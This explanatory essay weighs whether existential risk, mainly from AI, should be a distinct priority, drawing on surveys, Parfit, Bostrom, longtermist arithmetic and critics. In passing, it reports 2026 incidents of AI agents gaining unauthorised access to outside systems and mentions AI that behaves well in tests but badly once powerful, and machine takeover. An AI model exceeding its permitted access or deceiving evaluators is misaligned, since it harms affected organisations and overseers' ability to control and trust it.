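# Existential risk: a crisis of its own, or one worry among many social problems?

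## The question and its terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. The most commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Almost everyone in the debate agrees that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether the danger of it should be treated as a crisis of its own or should compete for money and attention with problems such as war, poverty, crime and a warming climate.

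That disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human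 extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon feared systems that would improve themselves faster than anyone could supervise them, but told CNN that the models then on sale carried no risk of extinction.

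Much of the reaction compared AI with other dangers. Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* answered the line about human activities with two counter-examples: an ongoing war in which one side has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and continued greenhouse gas emissions. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, compared AI with asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They quoted Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that if he had to choose between an escaped AI and an escaped virus, he would worry about the virus.

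The phrase "get in line" comes from an Indian Express editorial, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, as a joke about a public that has lived with nuclear weapons and melting glaciers for so long that it hardly notices one more apocalypse. The editorial does not argue that AI ranks below the other dangers. Taken literally, though, the phrase raises the difficulty of deciding what puts one danger ahead of another.

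Other critics doubted the warning itself. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post gave the public and regulators nothing to act on, such as a project to shut down or a law to pass. She was writing two days after the resignation, when the post already had more than 150 million views. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, called extinction arguments "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) and suspected that they help the companies recruit. Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are hard to convey. He also gave up his Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to accuse him of salesmanship than to accuse his former employer. These objections address whether the warning is true or useful, but not what a society should do if it is true.

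### Extinction, catastrophe and the long term

Existential risk covers more than human extinction. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts every way humanity could permanently lose its entire potential. That would include a world where billions live on under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, or one where people have permanently lost control to machines.

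A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Covid was such a catastrophe, and Ord says it may have killed more than 25 million people but was not an existential risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave some seven billion survivors, who might well rebuild. People arguing about whether AI is "worse than" climate change often mix up the two terms. One is thinking of extinction and the other of mass suffering, so both can be right about the question they have in mind.

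Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It gives its adherents a particular reason to fear extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. But people don't need to be longtermists to be alarmed by Coxon's deadline, because most people now alive expect to live to the end of the decade.

### A number and a mood

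"Pessimism" has two senses here. In philosophical writing, including David Thorstad's, existential-risk pessimism is the belief that existential risk this century is high, usually about 20%. In ordinary speech, a pessimist is someone who has lost hope. "Despair" is a better word for that mood, since a person can hold the belief without despairing, or despair without holding it.

Ord thinks humanity runs a serious chance of ruin within a century, but he does not despair. He closed his 2024 talk by saying that things were moving in the right direction, and he looks forward to what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and institutions keep it there. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports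 that he told interviewers he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger.

People can dread a catastrophe without having a probability in mind. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative remembers practising for nuclear war under a flimsy school desk and feeling that it would take a miracle to reach his tenth birthday. He has outlived that prediction and several later ones, and he greets the new one with some weariness, though he admits that his scepticism is slipping. A 2022 forum post discusses this kind of "crisis fatigue".

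Telling frightened people that despair harms them doesn't show that the danger is small or that the estimate is wrong. A lower estimate wouldn't necessarily cheer anyone up either, since a 1 in 30 chance of the end of everything is still appalling.

### What a crisis of its own would mean in practice

Someone who calls existential risk a distinct crisis may be making any of three claims. The first is that governments and donors should attend to this danger before others. The second is that the work needs separate institutions or money, so that it does not depend on agencies with other things to do. The third is that the danger justifies measures a society would normally refuse, such as Coxon's suggestion of a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

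Each of these claims can be true without the others. NASA runs an Asteroid Threat Assessment Project although, as Broad and Metz report, the agency puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. Asteroid risk therefore has a separate institution without having priority. Cleaner air, which Ord hopes for, could be made a priority without needing its own institution. Better filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light in offices and schools would help against an engineered pandemic, and an ordinary public-health budget could pay for them because they also prevent colds and flu. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders over a disease that was never going to end humanity, so unusual measures do not require an existential risk.

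A person can therefore accept one of the three claims and reject the others without contradiction. When somebody says that extinction is or isn't "just another problem", it helps to ask which claim they mean.

### How high the estimates run

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave 1 in 10 to unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones), 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. AI made up three-fifths of his total and was about 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe. Anyone who gives nuclear weapons priority over AI must either reject estimates like these or rank dangers by something other than existential risk.

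Ord's estimates are guesses, as he says, and he rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

By February 2024 he thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard pathways, partly because people had acted. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which lowered the estimated risk through better evidence rather than any action. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Washington and Moscow was two years from expiring, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on arms reduction had withdrawn. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI but no clear direction. He gave no new figures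 and said none of the old ones had changed much. Broad and Metz cite this talk as a recent post, but it predates the AI developments of 2025 and 2026, so it can't be taken as his assessment of them.

For AI, the longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Its 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The mean is more than three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

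AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and their answers were more than 18 months old when published.

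Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who gives them. At a public event at Harvard whose organisers borrowed the AI Impacts question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap with the AI Impacts survey to the audience's self-selection. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, but he did so in an interview series whose producers admit recruiting through their own contacts. When the trade publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years and 7.8% found it not plausible at all, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

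Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate prediction in forecasting contests. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if the technology advances slowly, and 10% if it advances rapidly. These figures are for a global catastrophe; the chance of extinction would be lower. The report also compares the groups on a far smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. These results suggest that estimates depend more on how fast people expect AI to advance than on their profession. Respondents also disagreed about whether earlier accidents would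 frighten governments into protective rules before AI could kill more than a tenth of humanity.

A researcher who gives a high estimate of extinction risk may still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while 46% expressed that level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their results don't refute each other.

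### The 2023 statement and the three views

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Both sides can cite the AI extinction statement. Those who want special treatment for the risk can point to the phrase "global priority" and to the grouping of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which have treaties and agencies of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind the statement, asked for "the same level of effort" as the world has given to nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Those who resist special treatment can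 point to the word "alongside", which adds AI to a list of risks without putting it at the top. The statement doesn't mention budgets, institutions or emergency powers, which probably made it easier to sign.

Three positions compete to fill that silence.

People who hold the separate-priority view think existential risk differs in kind from other problems because humanity cannot recover from extinction. They want societies to treat it as a crisis of its own, ahead of dangers from which recovery is possible.

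On the one-among-many view, existential risk is a serious but uncertain social problem that should compete for money and attention on the same terms as any other.

Supporters of the common-measure view would rank every problem on a single scale of costs and benefits, without favouring any category in advance. Preventing extinction would come first if, and only if, the next unit of effort did more good there than on any other problem.

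## The case for treating existential risk as a crisis of its own

The view that existential risk should be a separate priority owes most to a comparison that the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit drew near the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He then asked whether the gap between the first and second outcomes was larger than the gap between the second and third. He expected most people to choose the first gap, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thought the gap between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

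With about 8.2 billion people alive today, a war that killed 99% of them would leave some 82 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. Killing the survivors too would add only 1% to the death toll, but it would also end any chance of their having descendants and rebuilding. Parfit pointed out how long that future could be, since the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

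Parfit thought two quite different groups should agree with him. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would mourn the loss of all later generations' happiness. Others who care little about total happiness but value science, art and moral progress would mourn the loss of achievements that humanity had barely begun.

The comparison covers only how bad each outcome is, not how likely. A government might reasonably spend more on preventing the 99% war if it were much more likely. Parfit also assumed that the survivors would recover. If they never did, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between it and extinction would disappear.

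### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then also at Oxford, turned this kind of reasoning into a rule for choosing between projects, which he called "maxipok". In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he proposed that people who want to do good impartially, without favouring their own family, country or generation, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe.

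Under this rule, a vaccination campaign that saves a million children but has no effect on humanity's survival counts for nothing, so a project that slightly lowers the chance of extinction ranks above it. Bostrom softened this by calling maxipok a rule of thumb and granting that people have other moral aims. He meant it to guide the money and effort that people devote to the good of the world as a whole, which for most people is a small share of what they have.

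Even so, the rule needs a further argument that spending can substantially reduce the risk. Otherwise, trying to prevent extinction could be a poor use of money, even if extinction is the worst thing that might happen.

### Strong longtermism and a worked example

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who worked together at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, make that argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Strong longtermism goes further than ordinary longtermism. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future here starts about a hundred years from now. These decisions are how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should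 choose.

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the objection that the effects of any action fade with time. They accept that many do, but argue that some conditions of the world, once entered, last extremely long. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Human survival also lasts, in expectation, for a very long time. An action that reduces the chance of extinction therefore has an effect that does not fade.

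Their arithmetic uses expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The most cautious of their three estimates of the future population is 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) lives. It assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, a plausible lifespan for a mammal species, with no settlement of space and no conscious machines. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is worth as much as saving a million lives, because a hundred trillion divided by a hundred million is a million.

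To compare this with other ways of spending money, they estimate what such a reduction costs. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that saves a billion lives for a billion dollars, or one life per dollar. Malaria bednets, their benchmark for doing good in the near term, save a life for about $4,000.

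The result depends heavily on the AI figures. Assuming the same 10¹⁴ future lives, strengthening health systems against pandemics saves 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than bednets at 0.025, and completing the search for very large asteroids saves far fewer still. Both save many more lives than bednets on the larger population estimates, which include some chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious machines. Somebody who doubts those possibilities therefore has to rely on the AI figures, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. They also give a set of assumptions under which AI safety work saves fewer lives per dollar than bednets: 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it. They call that combination unreasonable but concede that this is contentious.

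The conclusion also depends on the present level of spending. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness (how little effort a problem receives relative to its size) crucial to their argument, and aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. So even on this view, existential risk would not necessarily remain the top priority as spending grew. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support a minimal longtermism, which covers a few risks and a few important decisions, but don't show that the far future should govern nearly every choice.

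### People who may never exist

Many people feel it is a mistake to give so much weight to people who may never be born. If humanity dies out next year, the hundred trillion future people never exist, so none of them suffers or misses anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that people have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones.

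Greaves and MacAskill concede that, on a person-affecting view, early extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", so the case for preventing it may no longer be stronger than the case for the best near-term projects. The deaths of the people alive at the time would still be terrible. They respond with a different kind of AI catastrophe, in which a dictator uses AI to make his rule permanent, or a machine with bad goals takes over and runs a large civilisation of its own. In both cases an enormous population will exist whatever people do now, but present choices affect how well those lives go, which matters on most person-affecting views.

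The answer works for permanent tyranny over humans. For a civilisation of machines, it works only if the machines are conscious or otherwise matter morally, which is uncertain. And it gives no extra reason to prevent AI from killing everyone, which is what Coxon said he feared.

Parfit's second group, who care about science, art and moral progress, regard the end of those things as a loss even if it harms no possible person. They can therefore still say that extinction is uniquely bad. But they can't multiply the loss by 10¹⁴ to argue that tiny reductions in risk are very valuable, because the value of a scientific tradition doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who live under it.

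Greaves and MacAskill give a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today, and they say their argument fails with even a modest annual discount on future wellbeing. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount. Economists are more divided, and in a survey of specialists that the paper cites, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

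If only the 8 billion people now alive count, then on the paper's cautious AI figures, $1 billion would save 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the price of saving a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, Hubinger's minimum for the next decade, and the same spending still prevented 1% of catastrophes, the price would fall to $125. On this count, whether spending on AI risk saves lives for less than bednets depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

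### Reasons that do not need the far future

Another argument for separate treatment is that societies cannot learn to manage existential risks from past failures. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules afterwards. Building codes and drug regulation improved in much the same way. Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would survive to learn from the failure, or at least nobody able to put things right, so precautions have to come first.

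This argument doesn't depend on how many people might live in future, so the person-affecting objection doesn't refute it. It supports separate institutions more strongly than it supports priority. Agencies and insurers usually set their budgets by past losses, so a danger that has caused none tends to get nothing. Asteroid defence is an exception. Greaves and MacAskill report that by 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, for $71 million, although no such impact had ever killed anyone.

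Astronomers could do that because they understand orbits. Nobody understands how an AI catastrophe would unfold nearly as well, which makes precautions both more necessary and harder to design. Societies do get some feedback, since people can learn a good deal about a larger danger from smaller accidents and near misses. Forecasters disagree about how much they would learn about AI this way. The argument also doesn't establish how probable the danger is, so it can't show by itself that a particular risk deserves attention.

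The 2013 article also gives an economic reason to expect neglect. Protection against extinction is a global public good: it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a worldwide system for detecting engineered viruses would cost $10 billion and bring benefits worth $100 billion. A country with 4% of the world's population, about the share of the United States, would receive roughly $4 billion of those benefits, so it would lose money by building the system alone. If every government reasons this way, none of them builds a system they all want. Future generations would also benefit, but they cannot vote or help pay for it.

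For the same reason, countries spend too little on cutting greenhouse gas emissions and on basic research, so this doesn't set existential risk apart from other global problems. It justifies treaties and shared funding for all of them. The argument about future generations is more distinctive, but it assumes that people who might never exist have a claim on people alive today, which the person-affecting objection denies. Only the argument about countries survives that objection. With AI, the incentives are arguably worse than those that lead countries to spend too little, because a company that builds a dangerous system keeps the profits and spreads the danger to everyone else.

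The last and simplest argument is that the catastrophe may come soon. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, kept introducing the danger of AI by discussing descendants in the year 30,000. He preferred to tell anyone under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He was then relying on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* makes the same case to readers interested in American politics, arguing that curbing existential risk should seem important to them "even without big philosophy ideas".

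Alexander constructed a case in which concern for future people changes the decision. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only present people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. But Alexander doubted that anyone faces such a choice. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He thought that spending the same amount on existential risk would reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

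MacAskill disagreed in a reply under the post. He granted that global catastrophic risk matters enormously even to people who care only about the next 20 years, but he thought their agreement with longtermists was fragile. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined because of the near-term danger might leave. Others might decide that AI could give the present generation something like immortality, judge the danger small by comparison, and try to speed up AI progress.

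Four years later, Bostrom himself made an argument of that second kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). The paper considers only people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and ordinary mortality. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would either kill her at once or give her 400 healthy years, with equal probability. Her expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 200, so on this measure she should accept a 50% chance of death. Bostrom's models also include factors such as discounting and the value of extra safety work, and in many of them even a high probability of catastrophe remains worth accepting.

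The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds that conclusion abhorrent. At 58, he is among the existing people who are supposed to benefit, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the exercise without calling the person-affecting stance correct, treating it as one element of a more complicated ethics. The models' results also depend on superintelligence delivering very large gains in health and lifespan to people alive today, which nobody can yet promise.

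Bostrom's calculation weakens the near-term argument for reducing risk from AI more than it does for other dangers. AI might help cure ageing, so people who care only about the living must weigh what they might gain from it against what they might lose. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics have no such benefit, so the same people have every reason to prevent them. Greaves and MacAskill thought that AI was the part of their case that still held on person-affecting views, but they were thinking of large future populations that will exist in any event. If only people now alive count, the case for reducing AI risk is doubtful.

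### MacAskill's later doubt about survival

The person-affecting objection comes from people who reject longtermism, but MacAskill, who accepts it, raises a different one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Guive Assadi, argues against maxipok on the ground that people can improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom had told utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", whereas MacAskill and Assadi want it weighed against other long-term aims.

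They imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also bring permanent authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, and so make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts:

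gain = (change in the chance of survival × value of the future if nothing else changes) + (new chance of survival × change in the value of a surviving future)

Let the surviving future be worth 100 without the world government. Humanity then has a 99% chance of surviving, so the expected value is 99. With the government, humanity is certain to survive, but in a future worth 95. The first part of the sum is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5, so the government lowers the expected value by 4. Under maxipok, only the first part counts, so the government is the better choice.

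Maxipok would be good advice if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since survival would then determine nearly all of the future's value. Bostrom had suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might refuse to learn it in case it changed his mind. They also reject the idea that value has a ceiling which any decent future would nearly reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) had already argued in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a very rich future could go morally wrong, and that only a narrow range of futures would be truly great.

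If they are right, longtermists should spend some of their effort on decisions that could become permanent this century. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, institutions that keep any one country or company from dominating advanced AI, and clauses that force governments to renew treaties on the rights of digital beings.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Against Maxipok* objected that the paper argues against a stronger rule than Bostrom may ever have held, and that showing better options exist doesn't tell anyone how to find them. Both objections have some force. Bostrom did call maxipok a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful despite a counterexample. But people might face the choice described in the world government case, and a rule that gives the wrong answer there should come with a warning.

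The objection leaves most of the separate-priority view in place. Extinction is still far worse than a war with survivors, and *Beyond Existential Risk* still calls preventing it important. The arguments about learning and underpayment apply equally to a bad constitution that nobody can ever amend. The priorities that MacAskill and Assadi add alongside existential risk are also long-term projects, so their objection doesn't support moving money from extinction research to hospitals or policing.

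### What supporters asked for in 2025 and 2026

Recent calls for special action on AI mostly rely on the danger to people alive today. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. They want an international treaty to halt the work, outside monitoring of computer chips powerful enough to train advanced systems, and a willingness to destroy forbidden data centres by force as a last resort. Besides these exceptional measures, they want governments to give the problem priority over nearly everything else.

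If their forecast is right, Bostrom's surgery will almost certainly kill the patient. Readers who put the chance of disaster at 5% or 10% have a harder choice, because the treaty has dangers of its own. Enforcing it with an air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. An authority strong enough to police the world's chips would also have some of the drawbacks of MacAskill and Assadi's world government, although a narrow inspection agency would have fewer of them than a state.

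Other proposals concern the speed of AI development. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were beginning to help improve themselves. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

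A company can treat existential risk separately by taking in Amodei's evaluators, without restricting anybody else. An agreed pace is an exceptional measure because societies normally want competing companies to race and often punish them for agreeing to hold back, but it is much milder than a ban. None of the three steps requires a government to rank AI above war or climate change in its budget. A modest probability of catastrophe would justify the evaluators, since they cost little and a company can remove them if they prove useless, whereas bombing a data centre would require far more confidence.

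## The case for treating it as one worry among many

A person can believe extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still want governments to handle the risk of it as they handle other risks. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts from several fields, took roughly that approach in October 2026. Its list of 17 leading threats includes childhood malnutrition, income inequality and air pollution alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission saw "extinction potential" in only two of them, nuclear war and the misuse of AI. The commission called for international cooperation on those two, as it did on climate change and pandemics.

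People give four separate arguments for treating existential risk as one worry among many: ordinary institutions can cope with it, new dangers frighten people more than familiar ones, a future danger cannot cancel the claims of people harmed today, and treating a danger as exceptional leads to exceptional power.

### Whether ordinary institutions are enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the argument about institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and expect it to change society over decades as organisations learn to use it. They do not expect anyone to hand important decisions to a system before it has proved reliable on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke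 traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten anyone's survival. A cleverer system might behave well in tests and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call that an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help people detect deception as well as enable it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because whether war happens depends on events that nobody can foresee, and more observation is unlikely to settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when nobody knows whether its true size is zero but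 we might find out through research. They put both the asteroid and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI in that category.

That is a reason to study the risk, and they do ask for more research and monitoring. But astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance, whereas the most informative test of a very powerful AI system may be to build and run it, and the result could come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual method of ranking such a danger by multiplying its harm by its probability. An insurer can price a car accident because there have been millions of similar accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no exact model, so forecasters give personal judgments that often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, if the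 assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

This leads them to favour resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and carry on. They sort measures to strengthen it into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be, and include support for a free press, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes more competition between AI companies and open releases of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. This part of their policy is a bet against the higher estimates of risk. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could accept the first three groups but would probably reject the fourth.

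In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argued that restricting access to the most capable models would gain a few months at most, because models anyone can download are only months behind, and that governments should use the time to strengthen defences. Automated tools have for years found software security flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders now use those tools more effectively than attackers. In biology, AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get.

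They also conceded that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming", and that the US federal government isn't known for competence at this kind of work. In his slides for a talk about the original essay, Narayanan is more hopeful about society's preparations for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." So the argument amounts to saying that ordinary institutions would be enough if they did their usual work, which many haven't done by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account.

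*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to *AI as Normal Technology*, grants that the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. Its main worry is biological attack, which it calls the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also claims that some of the paper's predictions, about how well AI would forecast events and persuade people, have already failed or soon will.

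A more basic reply, which extends Bostrom's point about learning from failure, is that a society can recover from a disaster only if somebody survives it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used large language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compare Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both find human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new threat, as they always have. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from extinction.

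Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but in this comparison the disagreement is about forecasts rather than values. If AI disasters will start small and grow, resilience is a sensible plan even for someone who cares only about extinction. But only the preventive parts of the plan, such as early warning and tighter control of dangerous materials, help if the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

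Some sceptics also object that the whole danger is hypothetical. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separated observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence, for which he found no evidence. In 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. None of those agents was a superintelligence, so the incidents do not refute El Louadi's narrower claim, but they do mean that loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control that September in practical terms, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous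 system.

### New dangers and familiar ones

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offered a psychological explanation for the alarm about AI. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz in September 2026. He said that because people drive more often than they fly, they wrongly think of airlines as dangerous compared with cars. He added that people neither understand AI nor feel in control of it, so it causes great social concern.

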